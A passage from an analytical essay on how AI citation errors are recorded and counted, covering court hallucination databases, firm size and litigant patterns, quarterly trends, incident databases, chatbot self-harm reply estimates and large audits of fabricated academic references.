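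The brief also cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the claim that filing a second motion to end a case, without new facts or law, is frivolous and deserves sanctions. *Peake* is a real case, but it concerns sanctions for a frivolous pleading and has nothing to do with second motions. A checker would have to read the decision to find the error, and a hurried one might stop after confirming that the case exists and involves sanctions for something frivolous.

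A search normally shows within a minute or two whether a case exists, but it occasionally misleads. The citation for the invented *Varghese* case led to a different, real case, and an unrelated *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* also exists. UNC Law Library recounts that when Judge Castel attached the fake opinion to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with working links, and took a few days to remove it.

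### The mix of errors

The legal website LawDistrict counted 3,609 AI errors in court cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026), 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts from Charlotin's database in almost the same proportions: about 1,500 for invented cases, 750 for misrepresentations and 500 for false quotations.

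We can run the share formula backwards on LawDistrict's figures by dividing each type's recorded share by its relative chance of being recorded, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. We assume that, compared with a misrepresentation, an invented case is ten times as likely to be recorded and a false quotation three times as likely. These ratios are not measurements.

| Type of error | Recorded share | Assumed relative chance | Share divided by chance | Implied true share |
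|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 53% | 10 | 5.3 | 14% |
| Misrepresentations | 26% | 1 | 26 | 68% |
| False quotations | 20% | 3 | 6.7 | 18% |

The ratios may be milder. If an invented case is three times as likely as a misrepresentation to be recorded, and a false quotation twice as likely, the true shares would be 33% invented cases, 48% misrepresentations and 19% false quotations. Misrepresentations outnumber invented cases if an invented case is more than about twice as likely as a misrepresentation to be recorded (53/26). A factor of two seems modest, given how much more work it takes to expose a misrepresentation.

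There is a reason to doubt large ratios, though. Once a court finds one invented case in a brief, it has good reason to check everything else, so misrepresentations in the same brief enter the record too. The Avianca entry, which lists both kinds of error, may be an example. This seems common in the Blaze News figures, which probably count the cases in which each type of error appeared, out of about 1,800 in total. If so, only 300 or so cases had no invented case law, and at least 450 of the 750 with misrepresentations must have had some. A misrepresentation may be much less likely to be discovered in a brief with no invented cases.

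How judges count errors also affects the mix of error types on record. In *Noland*, the court counted 21 false quotations in the opening brief, but wrote only that "many" of the cited cases did not support the brief's claims and that "a few" did not exist. Anyone who codes the decision can enter the number of false quotations, but has to guess the number of misrepresentations or leave it out.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit remarked that AI fabrications now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, instead of "the more easily recognizable fake cases". The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations of law or fact in the brief before it, but no invented cases.

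If Elrod is right about the trend, AI systems may have become less likely to invent cases. Lawyers may also have learned to look up the name of every case before filing, which would remove invented cases but leave false quotations and misrepresentations. Or judges may now be reading the cited cases more closely. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know the mix of errors in unedited AI drafts and in a random sample of filings. Elrod gave no figures for either. Her remark doesn't contradict LawDistrict's 53%, which may include older cases and many filings by people without lawyers.

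### Small firms

Riana Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers were being caught. She downloaded the US cases on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals. After removing a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve people without lawyers, she had 114. She read the court orders to see who was responsible and looked up the size of each firm, though she sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer practised alone.

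The cases involved 129 firms, including two government offices. Of these, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Small firms may well file more AI errors per brief. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support, which make it harder to check a chatbot's work. Large firms may get as many errors from their AI tools but have junior lawyers and clerks who remove them before filing. In that case, internal checking would explain the difference, and a large firm that cut its checking to save money could expect the same problem as a small one.

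It is also possible that small firms are no worse than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. We lack the base rate, which is the share of AI-assisted filings that come from firms of each size. If we take the small-firm share of recorded cases as 90%, small firms are overrepresented only if they produce less than 90% of AI-assisted filings.

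| Share of AI-assisted filings from firms of up to 25 lawyers | Recorded cases per filing, compared with larger firms |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 times as many |
| 80% | 2.25 times as many |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as many |

Even the correct number of filings would give only the rate of *recorded* errors. Small firms' errors might be easier to catch, for instance if their opponents are often larger firms with more time to check. On the other hand, a famous firm's error may be more likely to be reported because it makes a better story.

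Sullivan & Cromwell, a large Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Blaze News cites the case to argue that nobody can blame the problem on "mom and pop legal shops". The case shows that a large firm's checks can fail, but we would expect a few such cases even if small firms were several times more error-prone.

Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample, all from solo or small practices, were involved in more than one case. One, William Panichi, was called out in four cases within 30 days. He may have been unusually careless, but a first public reprimand also gives judges and opponents a reason to check a lawyer's other filings.

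### Plaintiffs

Lawyers for the plaintiff were responsible in 64 of the 114 cases (56%) and lawyers for the defendant in 35 (31%). The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies, didn't fit either category.

The imbalance between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers may arise because some defendants have no lawyer or because the two sides file different numbers of briefs. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also work in smaller firms, in which case this pattern and the previous one could have the same cause.

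Differences in detection could also produce the gap. If defence lawyers have more time and money to check citations, they will catch more of the plaintiffs' errors than plaintiffs' lawyers catch of theirs. The defence missed the plaintiff's false quotations in *Noland*, but the plaintiff's side caught the defendant's in *Flycatcher*. To test this explanation, we would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs each side's lawyers file and how often each side checks the other's.

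The same difficulty arises with counts by area of law. Of the 587 US entries that involved lawyers in October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 135 about contracts, 76 about torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), 68 about civil rights and 61 about employment. Contracts might rank first because contract lawyers are careless, or because there are a lot of contract disputes.

### ChatGPT

Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those 34, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five. Some cases involved more than one tool.

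Any number of the 80 cases without a named tool could have involved ChatGPT, so its share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 16% to 86%. A year later the database was much larger, but the range was even wider. By Vaquill AI's count, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries named a tool, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, which puts their share of all lawyer entries between 10% and 90%.

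The AI tools named in court decisions may not be typical of all the tools involved, because courts often depend on lawyers to say what they used. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. Her list of sources included two AI products, Casetext and vLex, but the court never established which product on the list, if any, had produced the false quotations. Lawyers may find it easier to remember and admit using a well-known chatbot than an AI feature inside another program.

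Even if ChatGPT was involved in half of all the cases, that could mean either that it makes more errors than other tools or only that lawyers use it for about half of their AI-assisted work. We can't tell which without knowing how much legal drafting lawyers do with each tool, and that figure is missing. For the same reason, we should be wary of the suggestion in The Straits Times that the database shows specialised legal tools to be more reliable. They may be, but direct tests are a better way to find out.

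Pfefferkorn concludes that the archetypal case is a small or solo practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. Each of these three traits is the most common in its category, but cases that combine them are not necessarily common. Courts identified ChatGPT in only 18 of the 114 cases, so at most 16% of the sample is known to have all three.

### People without lawyers

Pfefferkorn's download also contained 160 US cases in which the person responsible was representing themselves, more than the number involving lawyers. The proportion has changed little since. In October 2026, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%.

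There are good reasons to expect a high error rate among people without legal training. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, may lack access to a good legal database, and may not understand a real decision well enough to see that the chatbot has misstated it. Nobody else is likely to check the draft before it reaches the court.

Differences in how many AI-assisted documents each group files could explain the pattern equally well. There are about three entries involving self-represented people for every two involving lawyers. If AI-assisted filings came in the same ratio, both groups would have the same rate of recorded cases per filing. We don't know how many documents self-represented people file with AI help.

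False citations by self-represented litigants and by lawyers are probably also detected at different rates, but it is hard to say which are detected more often. A self-represented litigant often faces a professional lawyer who can easily look up a case, and a judge may be quicker to suspect AI when a layperson files a polished legal argument. Yet a judge who notices the error may ignore it or address it in one sentence, because the litigant has no professional duty to know better. A lawyer's false citation is more likely to lead to a hearing and a written order. Charlotin reduces this difference by including cases that ended in only a warning, such as that of a self-represented litigant in Delaware who cited one invented case and was allowed to refile. But that case would not have qualified if the judge had said nothing about AI.

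## What rising and falling case counts can show

A case record can't show how often AI systems err. A rise or fall in the number of cases shows whether the problem is getting worse or better only if nothing else that affects the count has changed.

### Three factors in every count

Write C for the number of recorded cases in a period, E for exposure, r for the error rate and π for the average inclusion probability. Multiplying exposure by the error rate gives the number of errors, and π is the fraction of them that enter the record:

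C = E × r × π

Dividing one year's count by the previous year's gives a product of three ratios:

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (π₂/π₁)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the error rate halves while use triples and inclusion doubles.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Filings with a false citation | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
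| Inclusion probability | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 300 | 3 |

The count triples even though each filing is half as likely to contain a false citation. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that AI systems had become three times less reliable. We would need outside information about both exposure and inclusion to work out how the error rate changed.

### How the court database grew

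Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI fabrications held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, 712 in December, 1,600 in June 2026 and 2,022 on 5 September. These are running totals, which keep rising even if errors become rarer, so the pace of new entries is more informative. The table uses the totals with reasonably exact dates, including 719 from Social Science Space (2026), 1,459 from Fortune (2026) and 2,334 from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

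| Date | Cases in the database | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| Around 1 January 2026 | 719 | 2.7 |
| 24 May 2026 | 1,459 | 5.2 |
| 5 September 2026 | 2,022 | 5.4 |
| 12 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.4 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.6 |

Fortune reports that such cases appeared two or three times a month before Charlotin started the project, and around five times a day by May 2026. That is roughly a sixtyfold increase. Lawyers and litigants were surely using AI more, but some of the increase must have come from better searching. Robert writes that Charlotin began the database in April 2025 because he found little data on the subject. He now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. For the first six months he gave four or five interviews a week, which probably brought in more referrals.

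The count for a given month can also change after the month is over. On 25 May 2025, the database had 20 cases from that month. Two weeks later, eDiscovery Today (2025) put the figure for May at 39. Six more days at the same pace would have added only about five, so the other 14 may have been decisions that took a few weeks to reach Charlotin. (The wording is ambiguous, though. "Identified in May" could also mean older decisions that he found that month.)

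Extrapolating from counts like these is risky. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. It also reports a projection by LawDistrict of 1,200 to 1,300 by the end of the year. Doubling 574 gives 1,148, so reaching even the low end of the projection would have required a faster pace in the second half, and the worldwide pace was already slowing.

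### The fall in 2026

Keckley (2026) reported in October for the legal news service Law360 that the number of cases worldwide had fallen in both the second and third quarters of that year. Robert gives Charlotin's figures as of 23 November.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recorded cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

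Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, which would mean that r has fallen. But the third quarter's count is 0.81 times the first quarter's, and many combinations of the three ratios multiply to 0.81.

Chance alone could explain the drop of 27 cases from the first quarter to the second. If cases arise independently, two quarterly counts of this size will typically differ by about 30 (the square root of 462 + 435). The drop of 86 from the first quarter to the third is much too large to explain by chance, but the third quarter is also more likely than the second to be missing cases that Charlotin hasn't found yet.

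### Late entry

The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but Charlotin has added 1,615 cases since January, so the figures can't be based on date of entry. If they are based on date of decision, the other 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. The database held only 719 cases at the start of that year, so about 225 of the 944, nearly a quarter, must have been added later.

Recent quarters look smaller than they will turn out to be because some cases are added late. The third quarter needs another 86 cases to match the first quarter's current count, which seems quite possible given that 225 cases from earlier years were added late. We can learn very little from the fourth quarter's 117 cases.

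A fairer test compares counts taken the same number of days after each quarter ended. On 24 May, 54 days after the end of the first quarter, the database held 1,459 cases. Between 719 and 944 of them dated from before 2026, which leaves between 515 and 740 since 1 January. On 23 November, 54 days after the end of the third quarter, the database held 493 cases dating from 1 July or later. The two periods are almost equally long, and the later one had between 4% and 33% fewer cases.

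The 4% figure assumes that all 225 late arrivals had reached the database by 24 May. If four fifths of them had, the fall would be 12%. Late entry therefore makes the fall look bigger than it is but probably didn't cause it, unless decisions now take longer to reach the database. That could have happened, since Charlotin told Robert that demand for interviews has eased, and fewer interviews may mean fewer referrals. Many courts also slow down in the summer, which would reduce third-quarter decisions regardless of what AI systems were doing.

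Court decisions also lag the filings they discuss. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a US appeals court heard oral argument in February 2026 about a brief a lawyer had filed earlier, and ruled on 30 March. Third-quarter decisions must therefore partly reflect the tools and habits of early 2026 or before.

### Judges who no longer write errors up

A judge who has seen dozens of false citations may deal with the next one in half a sentence. Charlotin's rules normally require more than a passing reference to AI, so the database could leave out the case even though the judge noticed the error.

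Judges differ in how much they write. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and thought sanctions would be appropriate. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". If Hamilton had agreed with his colleagues, readers of the ruling might never have learned how bad the brief was.

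The same court has also encouraged lawyers to look for errors. In *Dec v. Mullin*, it admonished a lawyer for citing two nonexistent cases and criticised the other side for failing to catch them. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) says the ruling creates no formal duty to audit an opponent's citations, but lawyers who read the ruling have an extra reason to check them.

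However, more checking may not lead to more recorded cases. Greenberg Traurig contrasts *Dec* with a New York bankruptcy case from April 2026, in which lawyers found invented citations in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it. That party then reported its own mistake to the court. If lawyers increasingly settle these matters by letter, and the party at fault quietly files a corrected version, the number of court decisions could fall while detection improves.

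We have no figures on how often judges notice an error but leave it out of their decisions, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) says it probably happens a lot. The title refers to 17 decisions from a single day, so American judges hadn't stopped writing about the problem by the end of March, though they may have begun to stop since then.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises Oliver Roberts's suggestion that US courts should have to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make such changes easier to see, because the count would depend less on who happens to tell Charlotin. But the count would probably jump in the first year simply because of the new rule, and it would still miss errors that drew only a gentle reminder.

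Changes in research tools can also affect the count. Westlaw and Lexis reworded their warnings about decisions that cite invented cases, and UNC Law Library found that a tracking alert stopped working. Anyone who relied on that alert would have found fewer such decisions even if courts were issuing just as many.

The barrister Matthew Lee's running total of UK cases rose from 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), but this does not necessarily contradict the worldwide fall. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and says he was wrong. However, his total includes suspected and disputed errors, and he warns that 100 entries are not necessarily 100 separate judgments. He could also have added more entries in October because he read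 more cases that month. To compare his list with Charlotin's quarterly figures, we would need to sort his entries by the date of each judgment.

### Checks before filing

Lawyers can also catch more errors themselves, using software that can now look up every citation in a draft, such as Charlotin's PelAIkan. If more lawyers use these programs, fewer false citations will reach the courts, even if chatbots invent as many as ever. The error rate per filing would fall while the rate per AI draft stayed the same. A fall in the number of court cases therefore doesn't show whether chatbots are inventing fewer citations or lawyers are catching more of them.

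Academic publishing gives some idea of how large this effect can be. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that software from the company Grounded AI flags about ten times as many suspicious references when publishers use it to screen submissions as when the company runs it on published papers. This suggests that publishers remove a large share of bad references before publication. We don't know the equivalent ratio for legal briefs.

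Name searches and better AI tools may also shift the mix of errors towards misrepresentations, which can by itself lower the count. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, an invented case had a 50% chance of inclusion and a misrepresentation had a 5% chance. If 66 of the 200 invented cases became misrepresentations, there would still be 1,000 errors, but the number of recorded cases would drop from 160 to 130. This 19% drop happens to match the fall between the first and third quarters of 2026.

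Better tools may also make people less careful. Axios argues in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. In that case, r and π would fall together. If each fell by 10% and use stayed the same, the count would fall by 19%, about twice the actual improvement in r.

Charlotin could easily be right that AI tools have improved, but we can infer at most from his figures that somewhat fewer *conspicuous* errors are reaching the courts and being written about there. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is true of the cases he has found, but estimating the total requires knowing how likely a case is to be included in his records, which nobody has measured.

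### Search effort

People outside the courts have also changed how hard they look. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs each paper through plagiarism-detection software, which shows where its references only partly match published bibliographies, and checks the suspicious ones by hand. She didn't do these checks before 2025.

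Her figure for January has a proper denominator, so it tells us something about submissions to that journal in that month. It can't tell us how much worse things have got. If she had rejected nobody for fake references in January 2024, that could mean that there were none or that she wasn't looking. (Audits that apply the same check to papers from different years do find an increase.)

One enthusiast can greatly increase the number of cases in a record. Michał Wójcik, who had just finished a PhD in neuroscience, wrote programs to look for mismatched details in samples of published references. According to Naddaf and Quill, he has identified more than 500 papers with faulty identifiers, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. A graph of PubPeer reports would show a surge when Wójcik started work, regardless of when the errors in the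 references were made.

### Two incident databases, two totals

Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, more than six times as many. The OECD also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

The difference comes from how the two databases work. People send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article they have read about an incident rather than searching systematically.

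The OECD gets clusters of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant events. The system processes the news in four-day windows, so it may count the same event again if a newspaper returns to the story a week later or reports on a lawsuit a year later. It also picks up articles that discuss a type of harm without describing a particular incident.

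The number of recorded incidents could double in a year because a few contributors to the AI Incident Database had more free time or, in the OECD's monitor, because journalists kept returning to the same stories. Neither total is a good measure of AI failures, and if the ratio between them changes, at least one is not a constant fraction of the actual number of failures.

### Chatbot replies about self-harm

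Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three factors. They produced the estimate, cited earlier, that chatbots mishandled about 2.4 million US conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2024. They also estimated the number of conversations in which users sought support, and compared 2024 with 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
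| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |

The two databases' raw totals show increases of different sizes. The extra entries were mostly reports of safety tests, general articles about the problem and repeated coverage of the same events. One entry in the AI Incident Database was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That entry and another broad one raised the database's estimate of harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

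The estimates in the last two rows start from the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to cover other chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were American. That gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. They filled the gaps in the data by linear interpolation.

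They then used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding up the months gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Finally, they estimated from OpenAI's published tests that ChatGPT's replies were undesirable in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By these estimates, 2.4 million of 4 million conversations had undesirable replies in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million did in 2025. The number of failures rose by two thirds while the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

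The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The researchers applied the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to both years and every chatbot, and counted one conversation per user per week. OpenAI gave some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, and had none for models before GPT-4o. The tests used especially challenging conversations, and models do worse in long conversations. Some users may also have chosen an older model than the default.

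The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If ChatGPT handled two thirds of the conversations in 2025 and other chatbots didn't improve at all, the overall failure rate would have been about 42% instead of 33%, with around 5 million failures. That would still be a fall from 60%, but it assumes that OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations.

The researchers describe their confidence as medium. In their simulations, they allowed each estimate of failures to be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of conversations by a factor of 1.5. Use rose while the failure rate fell in 58.6% of the simulations, the failure rate rose in 9.8%, and at least one of the trends was too flat to classify in the remaining 31.6%. These percentages may overstate the uncertainty about the rate because the simulations varied failures and conversations independently. The researchers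 had calculated failures from conversations, so a mistake about the number of users would change both and cancel out of the rate.

### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because stable biases cancel when we compare one period with another. If the true share of users in distress was 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, each year's estimate would double, but their ratio would still be 1.7.

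The method of measurement must also stay fixed. For a case record, this means that the average chance of an error being included must be the same in both periods (π₂/π₁ = 1). The count then changes in proportion to the number of errors, and dividing by the change in exposure gives the change in the error rate. Even if each type of error keeps the same chance of inclusion, a shift from invented cases to misrepresentations lowers the average. The self-harm estimate doesn't fully meet the condition either. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60%, so any mistake in applying OpenAI's figures to other companies affects the estimate more in 2025 than in 2024.

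A case's chance of entering a database can change even when researchers use the same method each year. Mengesha and colleagues ran the same program on the AI Incident Database for both years, and individual cases rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025. If their estimates are right, exposure tripled and the failure rate fell to about 0.55 of its former level, so the chance of inclusion must have risen about 1.8 times (3 × 0.55 × 1.8 ≈ 3). With so few cases, that apparent rise could be due to chance, but journalists may well have become more interested in such cases after the first lawsuits.

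We can sometimes draw a conclusion from a change in the count if we know only whether errors became more or less likely to be included. If the count falls by 19% and the average chance of inclusion has stayed the same or risen, the number of errors must have fallen by at least 19%, apart from chance variation. If people also used AI more, the error rate must have fallen even more. For the court database in 2026, it is unclear whether the chance of inclusion rose or fell. The Seventh Circuit gave lawyers a reason to check each other's citations more carefully, which would have made inclusion more likely, but late entry, subtler errors and reduced press interest would have made a given error less likely to be in the database by November.

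## Audits of references across whole bodies of papers

References in academic papers are among the easiest AI output to audit. Each one is a separate item, so a program can count them, and anyone can check whether the cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most other AI errors are embedded in long passages of text. Checkers must first decide which claims to test and then find evidence about each.

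References can be hard to look up because no database lists every publication and programs often garble references when they extract them from a PDF. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI through a checking program, which classed 939 of them (17.0%) as "phantoms" and left another 1,780 unresolved. But 737 of the phantoms were apparently real papers whose details the PDF extraction had scrambled. Another 154 had a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) that led nowhere, in some cases because the extraction had cut it short. The program found nothing resembling the remaining 48. The data could therefore support a headline rate of 17% if all the phantoms are counted, or 0.9% if only those 48 are.

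Checking by hand removes most of these false alarms. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Its software flagged 2,530 references. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking them and confirmed 739 as invalid.

Even a confirmed bad reference may have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found at least one untraceable reference in 1.61% of papers from 2025, but the average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.89%, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period.

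### The rise above the old level

Zhao and colleagues dealt with both problems by measuring change instead of judging individual references. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and they sampled 10% of these at random.

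They first searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that probably weren't academic references, which reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Cleaning up the remaining titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references on Google Scholar and accepted one if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

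Some real works still went unmatched, but the unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated that level as the ordinary rate of typing errors and obscure sources, and attributed only the excess to AI. If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025 (invented numbers), they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabrications, without knowing which ones.

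| Archive | References collected | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The sample from PubMed Central contains about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those would be around 700, so the figure of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 total for all four archives at 146,932, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

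This estimate assumes that the ordinary rate of unmatched references stays the same. If that rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1% in the example, a quarter of the references counted as fabricated would not be. This could happen if authors started citing more very recent preprints that the catalogues had not yet listed.

There is decent evidence that AI caused most of the rise. The rise was steepest from mid-2024 and appeared in all four archives, which process references in different ways. It was also larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). That correlation isn't conclusive on its own, because fast-moving fields both use AI heavily and cite very new work, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual papers.

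Other features of the method make the estimate too low. A reference with a real title and invented authors counts as genuine. An invented title may also count as genuine if enough papers have repeated it, because of the rule for Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. They consider their figures very likely to be a lower bound, which seems right if the baseline held.

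These percentages are shares of all references, including those that people found and typed themselves, so they don't measure how often AI systems make errors. Nobody knows what fraction of the references on arXiv AI tools supplied, but if it were a tenth, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that 3.9% of the AI-supplied references were fabricated.

On arXiv, senior authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without them. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. The same program checked everyone's references, so these gaps can't be due to who gets caught, as small law firms' prominence in the court record might be. Less experienced authors may still be as careful with each AI suggestion as experienced ones, and just use AI more.

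### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, so they could compare caught and uncaught material directly. By August 2025, the excess rate in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2%, which they report as 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. (Dividing 2.2% by the table's 0.39% gives 5.6, so they presumably used a slightly different comparison.) Yet they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation and appeared on arXiv.

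These figures are compatible because rejected manuscripts contain only a small share of all submitted references. If their fabrication rate is 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts and they contain 21.2% of the fabrications, they must contain about 6% of the references. Someone who studied only rejected manuscripts would overestimate the rate in accepted ones by a factor of 4.5 and miss nearly four fifths of the fabrications.

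The 21.2% doesn't measure how well moderators spot invented references, since they don't systematically check reference lists. They probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults, which tend to accompany invented references.

Journals have more time to check references, but they don't seem to remove many fabricated ones either. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked the published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

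This comparison includes only preprints that a journal accepted. If an editor rejected a paper because of its references and no other journal published it, it isn't among the 2,241. That may partly explain why the result looks so different from Grounded AI's finding that submissions contain far more suspicious references than published papers. Publishers that pay for reference-checking software also probably check more than other publishers do.

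### A few bad references in many papers

The cases that attract attention are often extreme. Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in published research, reported on an article about bowel surgery in a Springer Nature journal. A colleague of Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, could not find two of the works it cited. Waite looked up all 14 references and found that 12 did not exist.

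Such papers are rare in Zhao and colleagues' data. The table compares the rise in the share of papers with a few unmatched references to the change in the share of papers with at least half unmatched.

| Archive | Up to 10% of references unmatched | At least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 percentage points | +0.10 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.17 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

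Selection can easily hide this pattern from someone who knows only the notorious cases. Suppose a reader checks two references chosen at random from a paper. In the article that Waite checked, the reader has a 99% chance of picking at least one invented reference. In a paper with one invented reference out of 40, the chance is 5%. If there were 20 papers of the second kind for every one of the first, readers who checked two references per paper would catch about equal numbers of both kinds.

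Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small number of papers does not account for the problem. This is true if we count papers, but less clear if we count references, because a single paper can contain many unmatched ones. On SSRN, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 percentage points. If those papers have reference lists of normal length, they would add at least 1 percentage point to the unmatched rate, which is more than half of the 1.91% excess. In PubMed Central, the same calculation gives at most 0.02 out of 0.27 points, so the excess there is spread across many papers.

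### A much lower count from The Lancet

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the method. They took 2,471,758 open-access papers that PubMed Central had published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. Of these references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a paper's entry in the PubMed catalogue. (Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that either a DOI or a PubMed identifier was enough.)

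Topaz's program compared each of these references with the entry its identifier led to. If the two didn't match, it searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A real paper with the wrong identifier counted as a reference error, while a work that appeared in none of the four counted as fabricated. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published over just more than three years. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is twice as high for August 2025 alone.

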